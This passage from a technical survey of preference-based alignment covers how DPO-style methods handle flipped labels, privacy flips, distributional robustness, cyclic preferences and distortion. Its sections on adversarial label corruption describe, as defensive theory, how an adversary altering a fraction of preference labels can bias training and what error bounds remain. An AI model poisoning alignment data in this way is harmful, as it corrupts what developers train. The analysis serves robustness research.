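| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Conservative DPO hardly improves on DPO, which fits the calculation above. Robust DPO and UDPO have the same optimum with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, and their results differ by at most 3 points. Wang and colleagues tuned every baseline, but the table has no standard errors, so small differences are weak evidence.

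### An unknown flip rate

Both corrections assume that the developer knows the flip rate ε. If the true rate is 0.1 and the intended preference is 80%, the labels show 74%, and the estimate made from them depends on the rate the developer assumes.

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated preference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.3 | no finite estimate |

Overstating the flip rate ε exaggerates preferences, and beyond some point it drives the lead to infinity. Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO tolerates an overstated ε, but their proof assumes that every intended preference is certain (p = 1). Under that assumption, an infinite lead is correct and all disagreement counts as error. The guarantee does not apply if annotators genuinely differ.

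If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the data contain some information about ε. In the example with scores 0, 1 and 2, the three recorded log-odds are enough to solve for two score differences and the flip rate. But a small departure from Bradley–Terry would look like a different flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation instead. Held-out accuracy works for this even if the held-out labels contain flips, because flips at a constant rate turn an accuracy A into ε + (1 − 2ε)A, which preserves the models' order. But the gaps between models shrink, so the test set has to grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)² to detect them.

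### Flips that depend on the pair

If flip rates vary between pairs, they can change the order of responses even when every rate is below 1/2. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and both beat C 90% of the time. Annotators label A against B and B against C correctly, but flip 30% of the labels for A against C, perhaps because A is short and C is long. A's recorded win rate against C falls to 66%. Every majority is still correct, but if all three pairs are compared equally often, B now has more total wins than A, so both IPO and DPO rank B first. If a pair's flip rate exceeds 1/2, even its recorded majority is wrong, and this can't be detected from the labels alone.

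*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this kind of error by selectively flipping labels in HH-RLHF to create a bias towards shorter answers. With Pythia-2.8B, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO once the flip rate reached 20%. This may be because the model learns a systematic error as if it were a preference, and the correct labels then have the high losses.

Other methods try to find the flipped labels individually. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 1/2 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights, and a penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's preference contradicts the label strongly enough.

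Having only one label per pair limits how well any such method can identify flips. Let d be the true score difference, and suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Then even someone who knows d has probability 1/(1 + e^|d|) of misjudging whether the label was flipped, which is 12% at a difference of 2 and 0.7% at 5. Identifying every flip among n labels requires score differences that grow like log n. For 60,000 pairs, the differences must be about 11, so that the higher-scoring item is preferred 99.998% of the time and there is almost no genuine disagreement.

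Luo and colleagues prove that their method recovers the direction of a linear reward and the flips beyond a detection threshold, even when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong. The theorem assumes that rewards grow faster than log n and that training starts from a fit pointing in the right direction. In their language-model experiments, the win rate did not fall as flips rose from 10% to 30%, and it exceeded that of DPO on clean labels. The method may therefore also discount ordinary labels to which the model assigns low probability, which is useful if they are mistakes but harmful if they record a minority view.

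### Noisy labels in the first steps of training

Ordinary losses can also tolerate many random flips if training stops early. At the start, all score differences are zero, so every pair has the same gradient weight. The first step therefore follows the average of the signed features, and flips at a constant rate ε multiply that average by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Im and Li study this regime with the finite-step approach from their work on diverse values.

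One noise model flips labels at a constant rate. In another, an annotator prefers the better response with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the reward difference and a larger ω means more uncertainty, so mistakes are most common when the rewards are close. These labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model, with all rewards divided by ω, so unlike constant-rate flips, they don't change how DPO ranks the responses.

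The theorem concerns one-token responses and two clusters of prompt embeddings with opposite preferences. The embeddings lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and a number k measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability over N examples the error on new clean examples is at most a constant times

exp( −dk²/(5(2 + k)) ),

provided that ε is below 1/2 by at least a constant times ((2 + k)/k)√(log N/N). The required N therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to a logarithm, although the loss contains no correction for flips. The result covers DPO, IPO and the hinge loss used by a method called SLiC.

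The bound depends strongly on k. With d = 512 and N = 2,000, and ignoring the constants, k = 1 allows flip rates up to about 0.31 and gives an error of order e^(−34). At k = 1/8, no flip rate satisfies the condition. Im and Li also suggest that the theorem holds for unequal flip rates if ε stands for their average. That requires the rates to be unrelated to the embeddings, because mistakes concentrated in one part of a cluster would tilt the average direction.

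To test the predictions, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. The average embeddings of endorsed and rejected statements were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Under all three losses, the model tolerated higher flip rates on the first set before its accuracy dropped. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated endorsed from rejected statements more widely in both sets and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust. These results support the role of separation in robustness, but only for short, clean judgements with labels flipped at random.

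### Labels chosen by an adversary

The developer can correct for constant-rate flips because they distort the probabilities in a known way, but can't do this when an adversary corrupts the labels. In Peter Huber's corruption model, each label comes from an arbitrary unknown distribution with probability α and is genuine otherwise. At α = 0.1, a recorded preference of 55% could come from a true preference of 50% with every corrupted label favouring the first response, or from one of 61% with every corrupted label opposing it. The developer can't tell these cases apart with any number of labels, so an error of order α remains. The adversary can also reverse any majority below 55.6%.

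*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits the effect of wrong labels by replacing χPO's logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This loss never exceeds 1, whereas one wrong label can make the logistic loss arbitrarily large. IPO also uses a squared loss, but it squares the error in the log-ratio difference.

Their original bound left an error of κ√α, with κ as defined above. Weng and colleagues improved it for the same algorithm to

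κ · ( √( log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + α ),

up to a constant. Lower bounds for simpler problems show that the dependence on α is the best possible, although the factor κ may not be. With R = 1, V = 2 and C(π⋆) = 2, κ is about 21. At α = 0.01 the remaining error is then 0.21 instead of 2.1, which turns an empty guarantee into an informative one. At α = 0.05 even the improved bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. Weng and colleagues leave open whether the logistic loss permits a comparable guarantee.

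Zhou, Wu and Orabona consider a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole data set and then changes up to αn labels. For linear rewards and log-linear policies, the remaining error is of order √α/γ times a coverage factor. If the data cover every feature direction, reward fitting leaves an error of order α/(γξ), where ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences. This bound is not always better, because ξ is at most 1/d when there are d features and the feature differences have length at most 1.

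An earlier paper, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), allowed the adversary to alter the responses' features as well as the labels. According to Zhou, Wu and Orabona, its general bound leaves an error of order α^(1/4) in their setting.

### Flipping labels on purpose for privacy

A preference label can reveal an annotator's political or medical views. Under randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each annotator's device flips the label with a known probability before sending it, so the assumption of a known, constant flip rate holds by design. A privacy parameter s sets the flip rate to ε = 1/(1 + e^s), so a smaller s gives more privacy. At s = 1, the device flips 27% of labels, and the developer needs about 4.7 times as many pairs as it would without flipping.

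If an adversary is also present, the order of events matters. When corruption comes first, the privacy flips shrink its effect by 1 − 2ε, and the correction for the flips restores it to order α. When the adversary acts after the flips, nothing shrinks the effect, but the correction still multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2ε). In the theorem of Weng and colleagues, the error that remains at any n is

- κα if corruption precedes privatisation,
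- κα/(1 − 2ε) if it follows.

At s = 1 the second is 2.2 times the first. The algorithm does not require α or the order as input, and both rates are optimal apart from κ. Weng and colleagues prove the same separation for training that collects new labels. For the stronger adversary, Zhou, Wu and Orabona also find an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) when corruption comes last. They suspect that a better analysis could reduce this factor when coverage is incomplete.

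When privacy requirements are strict, flipping labels greatly increases the statistical error, by a factor of 20 at s = 0.1. If annotators trust the developer with their raw labels, a second version of SquareχPO applies the privacy protection to the released policy instead. It draws that policy at random, giving policies with higher loss a lower probability. This increases the statistical error only about fourfold at s = 0.1 and also protects the prompts and responses. But it requires sampling from a distribution over all candidate policies, which is infeasible for a language model.

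### Training for the worst case nearby

Distributionally robust methods minimise the largest expected loss over all data distributions within a distance ρ of the observed one, without modelling how mistakes arise. They differ in which part of the data may shift.

- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the prompts change, which guards against unfamiliar questions rather than wrong labels.
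- *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets prompts, responses and labels change together, and measures distance by either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other.
- *TPO* (2026) sets separate limits for the mixture of user groups, the prompts and the preferences within each group.

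*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* notes that the Wasserstein and KL versions come with sample-complexity bounds. When the worst-case loss is strongly convex, a standard argument gives a parameter error of order n^(−1/4) for such methods, because the sample determines that loss to within order n^(−1/2) and the squared parameter error is proportional to the gap in loss. The error is measured from the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss, which generally differ from those that are best for the true preferences.

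If the loss lies between 0 and M, a shift of ρ in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, raises the average loss by at most ρM. With unlimited data, the robust minimiser's population risk is therefore at most ρM above the lowest in the class. For scores clipped at B = 1, M is 2.13, so ρ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.11. If the class contains the best function, the calibration inequality then allows an accuracy gap of up to 0.46.

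For label errors, worst-case training also moves the estimate away from the de-biased answer. Suppose the true probability of a recorded label may be as low as 1 − ρ. When the recorded winner's lead u is positive, the worst case adds ρu to the DPO loss, the same term that conservative DPO adds with ε = ρ. Flips at a constant rate already shrink the preferences, and this term shrinks them further, whereas robust DPO enlarges them. The term can still help when each pair has only one label, because it stops the lead from growing beyond log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 for ρ = 0.05.

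## Disagreeing annotators and cyclic preferences

When annotators genuinely disagree about an answer, there is no single intended label to recover. If giving each response a single score cannot capture the whole group's preferences, some error remains no matter how many pairs the developer collects or how large the network is.

### Triangle-curl

Write ω(y,y′) for the log-odds of preferring y to y′ on a given prompt, log[p/(1 − p)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals the score of y minus the score of y′, so the scores cancel around any three responses:

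ω(y₁,y₂) + ω(y₂,y₃) + ω(y₃,y₁) = 0.

Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. The triangle-curl I is the average of its square over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution. It is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry score exists. The cancellation above shows that I is zero if a score exists. Conversely, if all the sums are zero, we can pick any response y₀ and give every response y the score ω(y,y₀). The difference between two such scores is then the correct log-odds.

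Preferences can violate this condition without being cyclic. In the example of randomly flipped labels, every majority stayed correct, but no set of scores fitted the log-odds.

To bound the effect on the logistic risk, let s⋆(y) be the average log-odds of y against a random response. Among all scores, s⋆ has the differences closest to ω in mean square, and the remaining mean squared error is exactly I/3. Since an error e in the log-odds costs at most e²/8, the lowest excess risk in a score class, measured against all functions, is at most

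D/8 + I/24,

where D is the smallest mean squared gap between score differences in the class and those of s⋆. A larger network reduces D, whereas I depends only on the annotators' preferences and on which prompts and responses they see.

A lower bound of δ²I/6 also holds when every true preference probability, and every probability the class can predict, lies between δ and 1 − δ. Both bounds assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the log-odds have a finite mean square, which rules out unanimous preferences.

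### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. The score with the lowest risk is constant. Rotating any score, so that B gets A's value, C gets B's and A gets C's, leaves the risk unchanged because the cycle is symmetric. Averaging the three rotations gives a constant score, and its risk is no higher because the risk is convex in the scores.

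A constant score predicts 50% for every pair. For two different responses, its excess risk is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201. Two independent draws differ two thirds of the time, so the overall excess risk is 0.0134. Three different responses have a curl of size 3 log 1.5, or 1.22, and three independent draws all differ with probability 2/9, so I = 0.329 and the upper bound is I/24 = 0.0137. No sample size or network size can bring the excess risk below 0.0134, because a constant is the best score even when the preference probabilities are known exactly.

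The table also shows stronger cycles. The lower bound uses the largest δ that the true probabilities allow and assumes the model's predictions stay in the same range.

| Each response beats the next | Lower bound | Excess risk of the best score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.009 | 0.0134 | 0.0137 |
| 75% | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 90% | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.402 |

The upper bound is tight only for weak cycles. The proof supports a tighter lower bound of δ(1 − δ)I/6, which is 0.0132 for the weakest cycle. Even so, sampling error can easily hide a weak cycle. With scores clipped at 1, the confidence term in Theorem 12 doesn't fall to 0.0137 until there are about 180,000 pairs.

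The constant score, which has the lowest risk, is also not the most accurate. It ties every pair of different responses, so its accuracy on them is 50%. The ranking A, B, C matches the majority preference on two of the three pairs and reaches 53%, while a predictor that doesn't use scores could match it on all three and reach 60%.

### How pooling creates cycles

A cycle can arise even if every annotator has consistent preferences. Suppose 40% of annotators have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other 60% have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and the two groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders.

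| Comparison | 40% group | 60% group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 99.3% | 26.9% | 55.9% |
| B over C | 99.3% | 26.9% | 55.9% |
| C over A | 0.005% | 88.1% | 52.8% |

The larger group has only mild preferences between neighbouring responses, so the minority's strong preferences outweigh them. Between A and C, the larger group is nearly unanimous and outweighs the minority.

Two groups of equal size can't produce a majority cycle, because the pooled majority prefers whichever item has the higher sum of the two groups' rewards. Their pooled data still generally fit no Bradley–Terry model, since averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging scores. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Then A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that matched those two figures would have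 A beating C 83% of the time, but the pooled figure is 74%.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward can reproduce every majority preference if and only if the responses contain no such cycle. It also proves that, when annotators' rankings are random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. However, a cycle can be almost certain to exist even when most triples are not cyclic. When a large group ranks responses at random, about 9% of triples are cyclic, which is about 100 of the 1,140 triples that twenty responses form.

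### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited pairs, maximum likelihood still finds the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The same rule applies to DPO with a limited policy class, but here even an unlimited class could not represent the true probabilities.

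The weights can hide the problem. In the 60% cycle, if annotators compare only A with B and B with C, a score fits both comparisons perfectly but predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The data can't reveal this error because they contain no comparisons of A with C.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on 16 synthetic items. When the data followed a Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the preference probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. They then altered the preferences so that no set of scores fitted them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. The learned scores approached the best-fitting ones as well as before, but the error in the probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. That error was still falling at the largest sample, so the part that more data would not remove is somewhat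 smaller than 6.6 points.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry score. If the winner always comes from one distribution p₊ and the loser, independently, from another distribution p₋, the score is log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. A developer can arrange this by pairing the outputs of a "good" and a "bad" generator. The score then measures which generator was more likely to have written a response, so it measures quality only if the generators differ in quality and in little else. Editing a bad response to make the good one breaks the independence, which they treat as a warning sign.

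Even when a score exists, learning it requires large reward differences and comparisons that connect the responses of interest. To test this on real data, linear rewards were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and evaluated on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on UltraFeedback gave an accuracy of 82%, against 74% for HH-RLHF, whose comparisons are less informative about the test responses.

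### Representation error and aggregation error

A reward model cannot reproduce a preference between two responses that it represents identically. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, therefore study scores computed from an embedding of each response. Let p̃ be the pooled preference probability averaged over all pairs with the same embeddings. The excess risk relative to the best of all functions is then exactly the sum of two average KL divergences.

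- The embedding loss is the divergence of p̃ from the true probability p. It measures what the embedding discards.
- The agreement cost is the divergence of the model's prediction from p̃. Part of it may remain because no score can reproduce p̃.

Suppose three equally likely responses form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. An embedding that separates all three has no embedding loss, and the best score has an agreement cost of 0.038. If the embedding merges A and C, the averaged preferences become 50% everywhere. A constant score fits them perfectly, so the agreement cost falls to zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.038 and the total stays the same.

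Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least 1/18 of the average of κ times the squared curl, where κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. This lower bound is 0.012 in the example with a fully separating embedding. The result applies to rewards whose predictions are no further from 50% than p̃ is. The proof extends to DPO.

They conclude that an embedding can be too rich as well as too coarse. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, adding dimensions to the embedding lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. But a richer embedding cannot by itself raise the lowest achievable total, because every score available with the coarser embedding is also available with the richer one. An intermediate optimum must come from limited data, imperfect fitting or the restriction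 on the rewards. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for discarding information about responses.

### Distortion

A score that predicts labels well can still lead to a policy that serves people badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large this shortfall can be. In their model, each annotator assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y′))). A larger b makes choices more predictable. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. If training limits the KL divergence from the reference policy, both policies must satisfy that limit.

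Some distortion is unavoidable when each annotator labels one pair. Let b = 5, and suppose 19.9% of annotators give a response S a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give S a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. All comparisons then come out 50–50, so no method can tell S from the others, even though S has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080. If there are many responses, a method that guesses will almost always miss S, and the average utility of its choice will be lower by a factor of about 2.5. The Bradley–Terry model fits these pooled preferences exactly, with equal scores, so the triangle-curl is zero and does not detect the distortion.

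In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2)(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for the policy whose worst win rate against any permitted rival is highest, which is the minimax winner. Such a policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy π⋆ with the highest average utility. To convert this win rate into utilities, Gölz and colleagues use a straight-line bound:

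σ(b(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ b(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(b) − 1/2)/b.

Averaging over annotators shows that the learned policy has at least 4ℓ times the average utility of π⋆, which gives the limit of 1/(4ℓ) above. For reward fitting without a KL limit, the proof uses this bound twice, which squares the factor. DPO has the same distortion as reward fitting in this model.

| b | Most one-sided choice | Nash learning | Reward fitting or DPO, upper bound |
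|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true distortion of reward fitting may be well below the upper bound, but for large b it is at least about b, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

The analysis of reward fitting relies on its link to the Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the share of comparisons they win. Unrestricted maximum-likelihood rewards produce the same order if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution. IPO also maximises this share, minus its KL penalty, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model.

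The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so reward fitting favours red although three of the five people like blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but nobody ranks red last, and red also has the higher average utility if the two people who rank blue last dislike it strongly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward fitting can contradict majorities even when every pair is compared equally often.

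Reward fitting can do much worse with a KL limit, where its distortion can grow exponentially with b. For example, let b = 10 and suppose 99.98% of annotators give A, B and C utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, while the other 0.02% give them 0, 1 and 0. Because of this minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.025% of the time against 0.022%). If nearly all comparisons include C, these win rates determine the rewards, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the reference policy also almost never produces C, the KL limit effectively restricts the policy to A and B, and it produces B, with an average utility of 0.0002 instead of 0.1.

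This example is extreme, since telling the two win rates apart would take millions of labels. It also depends on a mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the distortion can be without that mismatch. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the distortion of reward fitting can be unbounded even for fixed b. The guarantee for Nash learning in the table holds in all these cases.

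Its finite-sample error is modest for a single prompt. With ten equally likely responses, b = 5 and 60,000 annotators, the error is about 0.03 in average utility, ignoring constants. But all 60,000 labels are on that one prompt, and the theory does not cover generalisation between prompts.

### Remedies and their cost in labels

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate model for each group of annotators. If a Bradley–Terry model with d weights holds within each group, the expected excess risk of maximum likelihood on n pairs is about d/(2n) by standard large-sample theory. With 100 weights and 10,000 pairs, this is 0.005. Splitting those pairs equally among ten groups leaves 1,000 per group and raises the excess risk within each group to 0.05.

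Splitting the data is worthwhile if the groups differ enough. Suppose half the annotators prefer the first response in a pair 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 40% of the time. Predicting the pooled 60% for everyone adds 0.086 to the risk on that pair, whereas fitting two models instead of one adds only 0.005 in the example above. However, the developer must know which group each annotator belongs to, and people within a group may still disagree.

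Separate models are impractical when groups overlap, because 20 yes-or-no characteristics define about a million combinations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead train one policy that takes group membership as an input. Their algorithm, GLHF, needs one comparison per user. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every group at once, no fixed rival policy beats the learned one by an average margin of more than

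8√z + 8z, with z = RH/(nw).

The margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. w is the group's share of users. For m possible responses, R is m − 1 if the algorithm chooses which pairs to show, and m(m − 1)/2 if it draws them uniformly. H is the KL limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups.

For one prompt with ten responses and a KL limit of 1, achieving a margin of 0.1 for the whole population with 95% confidence takes about 400,000 users, even when the algorithm chooses the pairs. With 20 groups, the smallest containing 5% of users, it takes about 15 million. The size of the smallest group increases the number by a factor of 20, and the number of groups adds only a factor of about 2.

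If individual annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model, GLHF asymptotically gives every group the best possible distortion guarantee. The guarantee improves when members of a group share a favourite response. Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per respondent. Its average worst-group distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A model could also take each annotator's identity as an input, but learning k numbers about a person's taste requires at least on the order of k labels from that person.

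General preference models still use the pooled data but replace each response's single score with a vector v of 2k coordinates. The log-odds that one response is preferred to another are vᵀWv′, where W is a skew-symmetric matrix (Wᵀ = −W). With k = 1, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart reproduce the 60% cycle exactly. These models need to embed each response only once, whereas a model that reads both responses together has to process every pair.

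This flexibility requires more labels. Scores for ten responses have nine free differences, while arbitrary preferences among them have 45 free probabilities. By the d/(2n) rule, learning arbitrary preferences therefore takes five times as many labels for the same estimation error. Models that use v fall between the two, depending on how many coordinates v has. General preferences also leave no reward to maximise. Nash learning can replace reward maximisation, but the impossibility theorem that accompanies χPO shows that the data must then also cover the policy's strongest rivals.

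A purely cyclic form has trouble representing ordinary rankings. In two dimensions, each response beats those on one side of it, so no response can beat all three members of a cycle spread around a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that any fixed number of dimensions fails for some cycle. They therefore add a scalar score to the cyclic term, much as Wills and colleagues split log-odds into score differences and a remainder.

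With Gemma-2B-it, the combined model improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 1.23%. Huang and colleagues highlight its results on questions with several equally good answers. These questions involve ties rather than cycles, so the gain may have little to do with cyclic preferences.

### The case for a single score

A single score can rank any number of responses, works with standard reinforcement learning, and has the fewest parameters to estimate. It may also fit well enough. In the earlier example where half the annotators were indifferent, the departure from Bradley–Terry adds only about 0.003 to the logistic risk. With 100 features, estimation error is larger than that until the developer has about 18,000 pairs, so with fewer pairs a more general model could easily predict worse.

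Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the objections from voting theory are less serious in practice. They show that, under mild assumptions, reward-based training respects pairwise majorities and selects a response that beats every other, if there is one. According to Dong and colleagues, the result assumes that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Developers usually collect data this way, but in the example of the five people and their colours, everyone ranks everything.

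There appears to be no published estimate of how often human comparisons of language-model responses form cycles, and ordinary preference data are poorly suited to measuring it. Most data sets never compare all three pairs in a triple, and a ranking by one annotator can't contain a cycle. If every preference is 50–50, three single labels on three pairs form a cycle 25% of the time by chance, compared with 28% in the 60% cycle. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,700 triples.

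A formal test can detect departures from a score model without showing that preferences are intransitive. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, point out that preferences with a cyclic component are still transitive unless that component outweighs the differences in score.

Language models that act as judges produce many cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) reports a non-transitivity rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. The published version, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a filter that removes the comparisons that cause the cycles. Human annotators agreed on only 34% of the removed comparisons, against 53% of the rest, so many of the cycles probably involve responses of similar quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation: a model switches between several consistent orderings, and pooling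 its answers creates the cycles. Neither paper gives a non-transitivity rate for human annotators.

Researchers also dispute whether individual people have cyclic preferences, since random variation in choices can look like a cycle. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) found that cycles can be the most common pattern, even after allowing for such variation. But the study used lotteries designed to produce cycles, so the result doesn't show how often cycles arise when people compare written answers.
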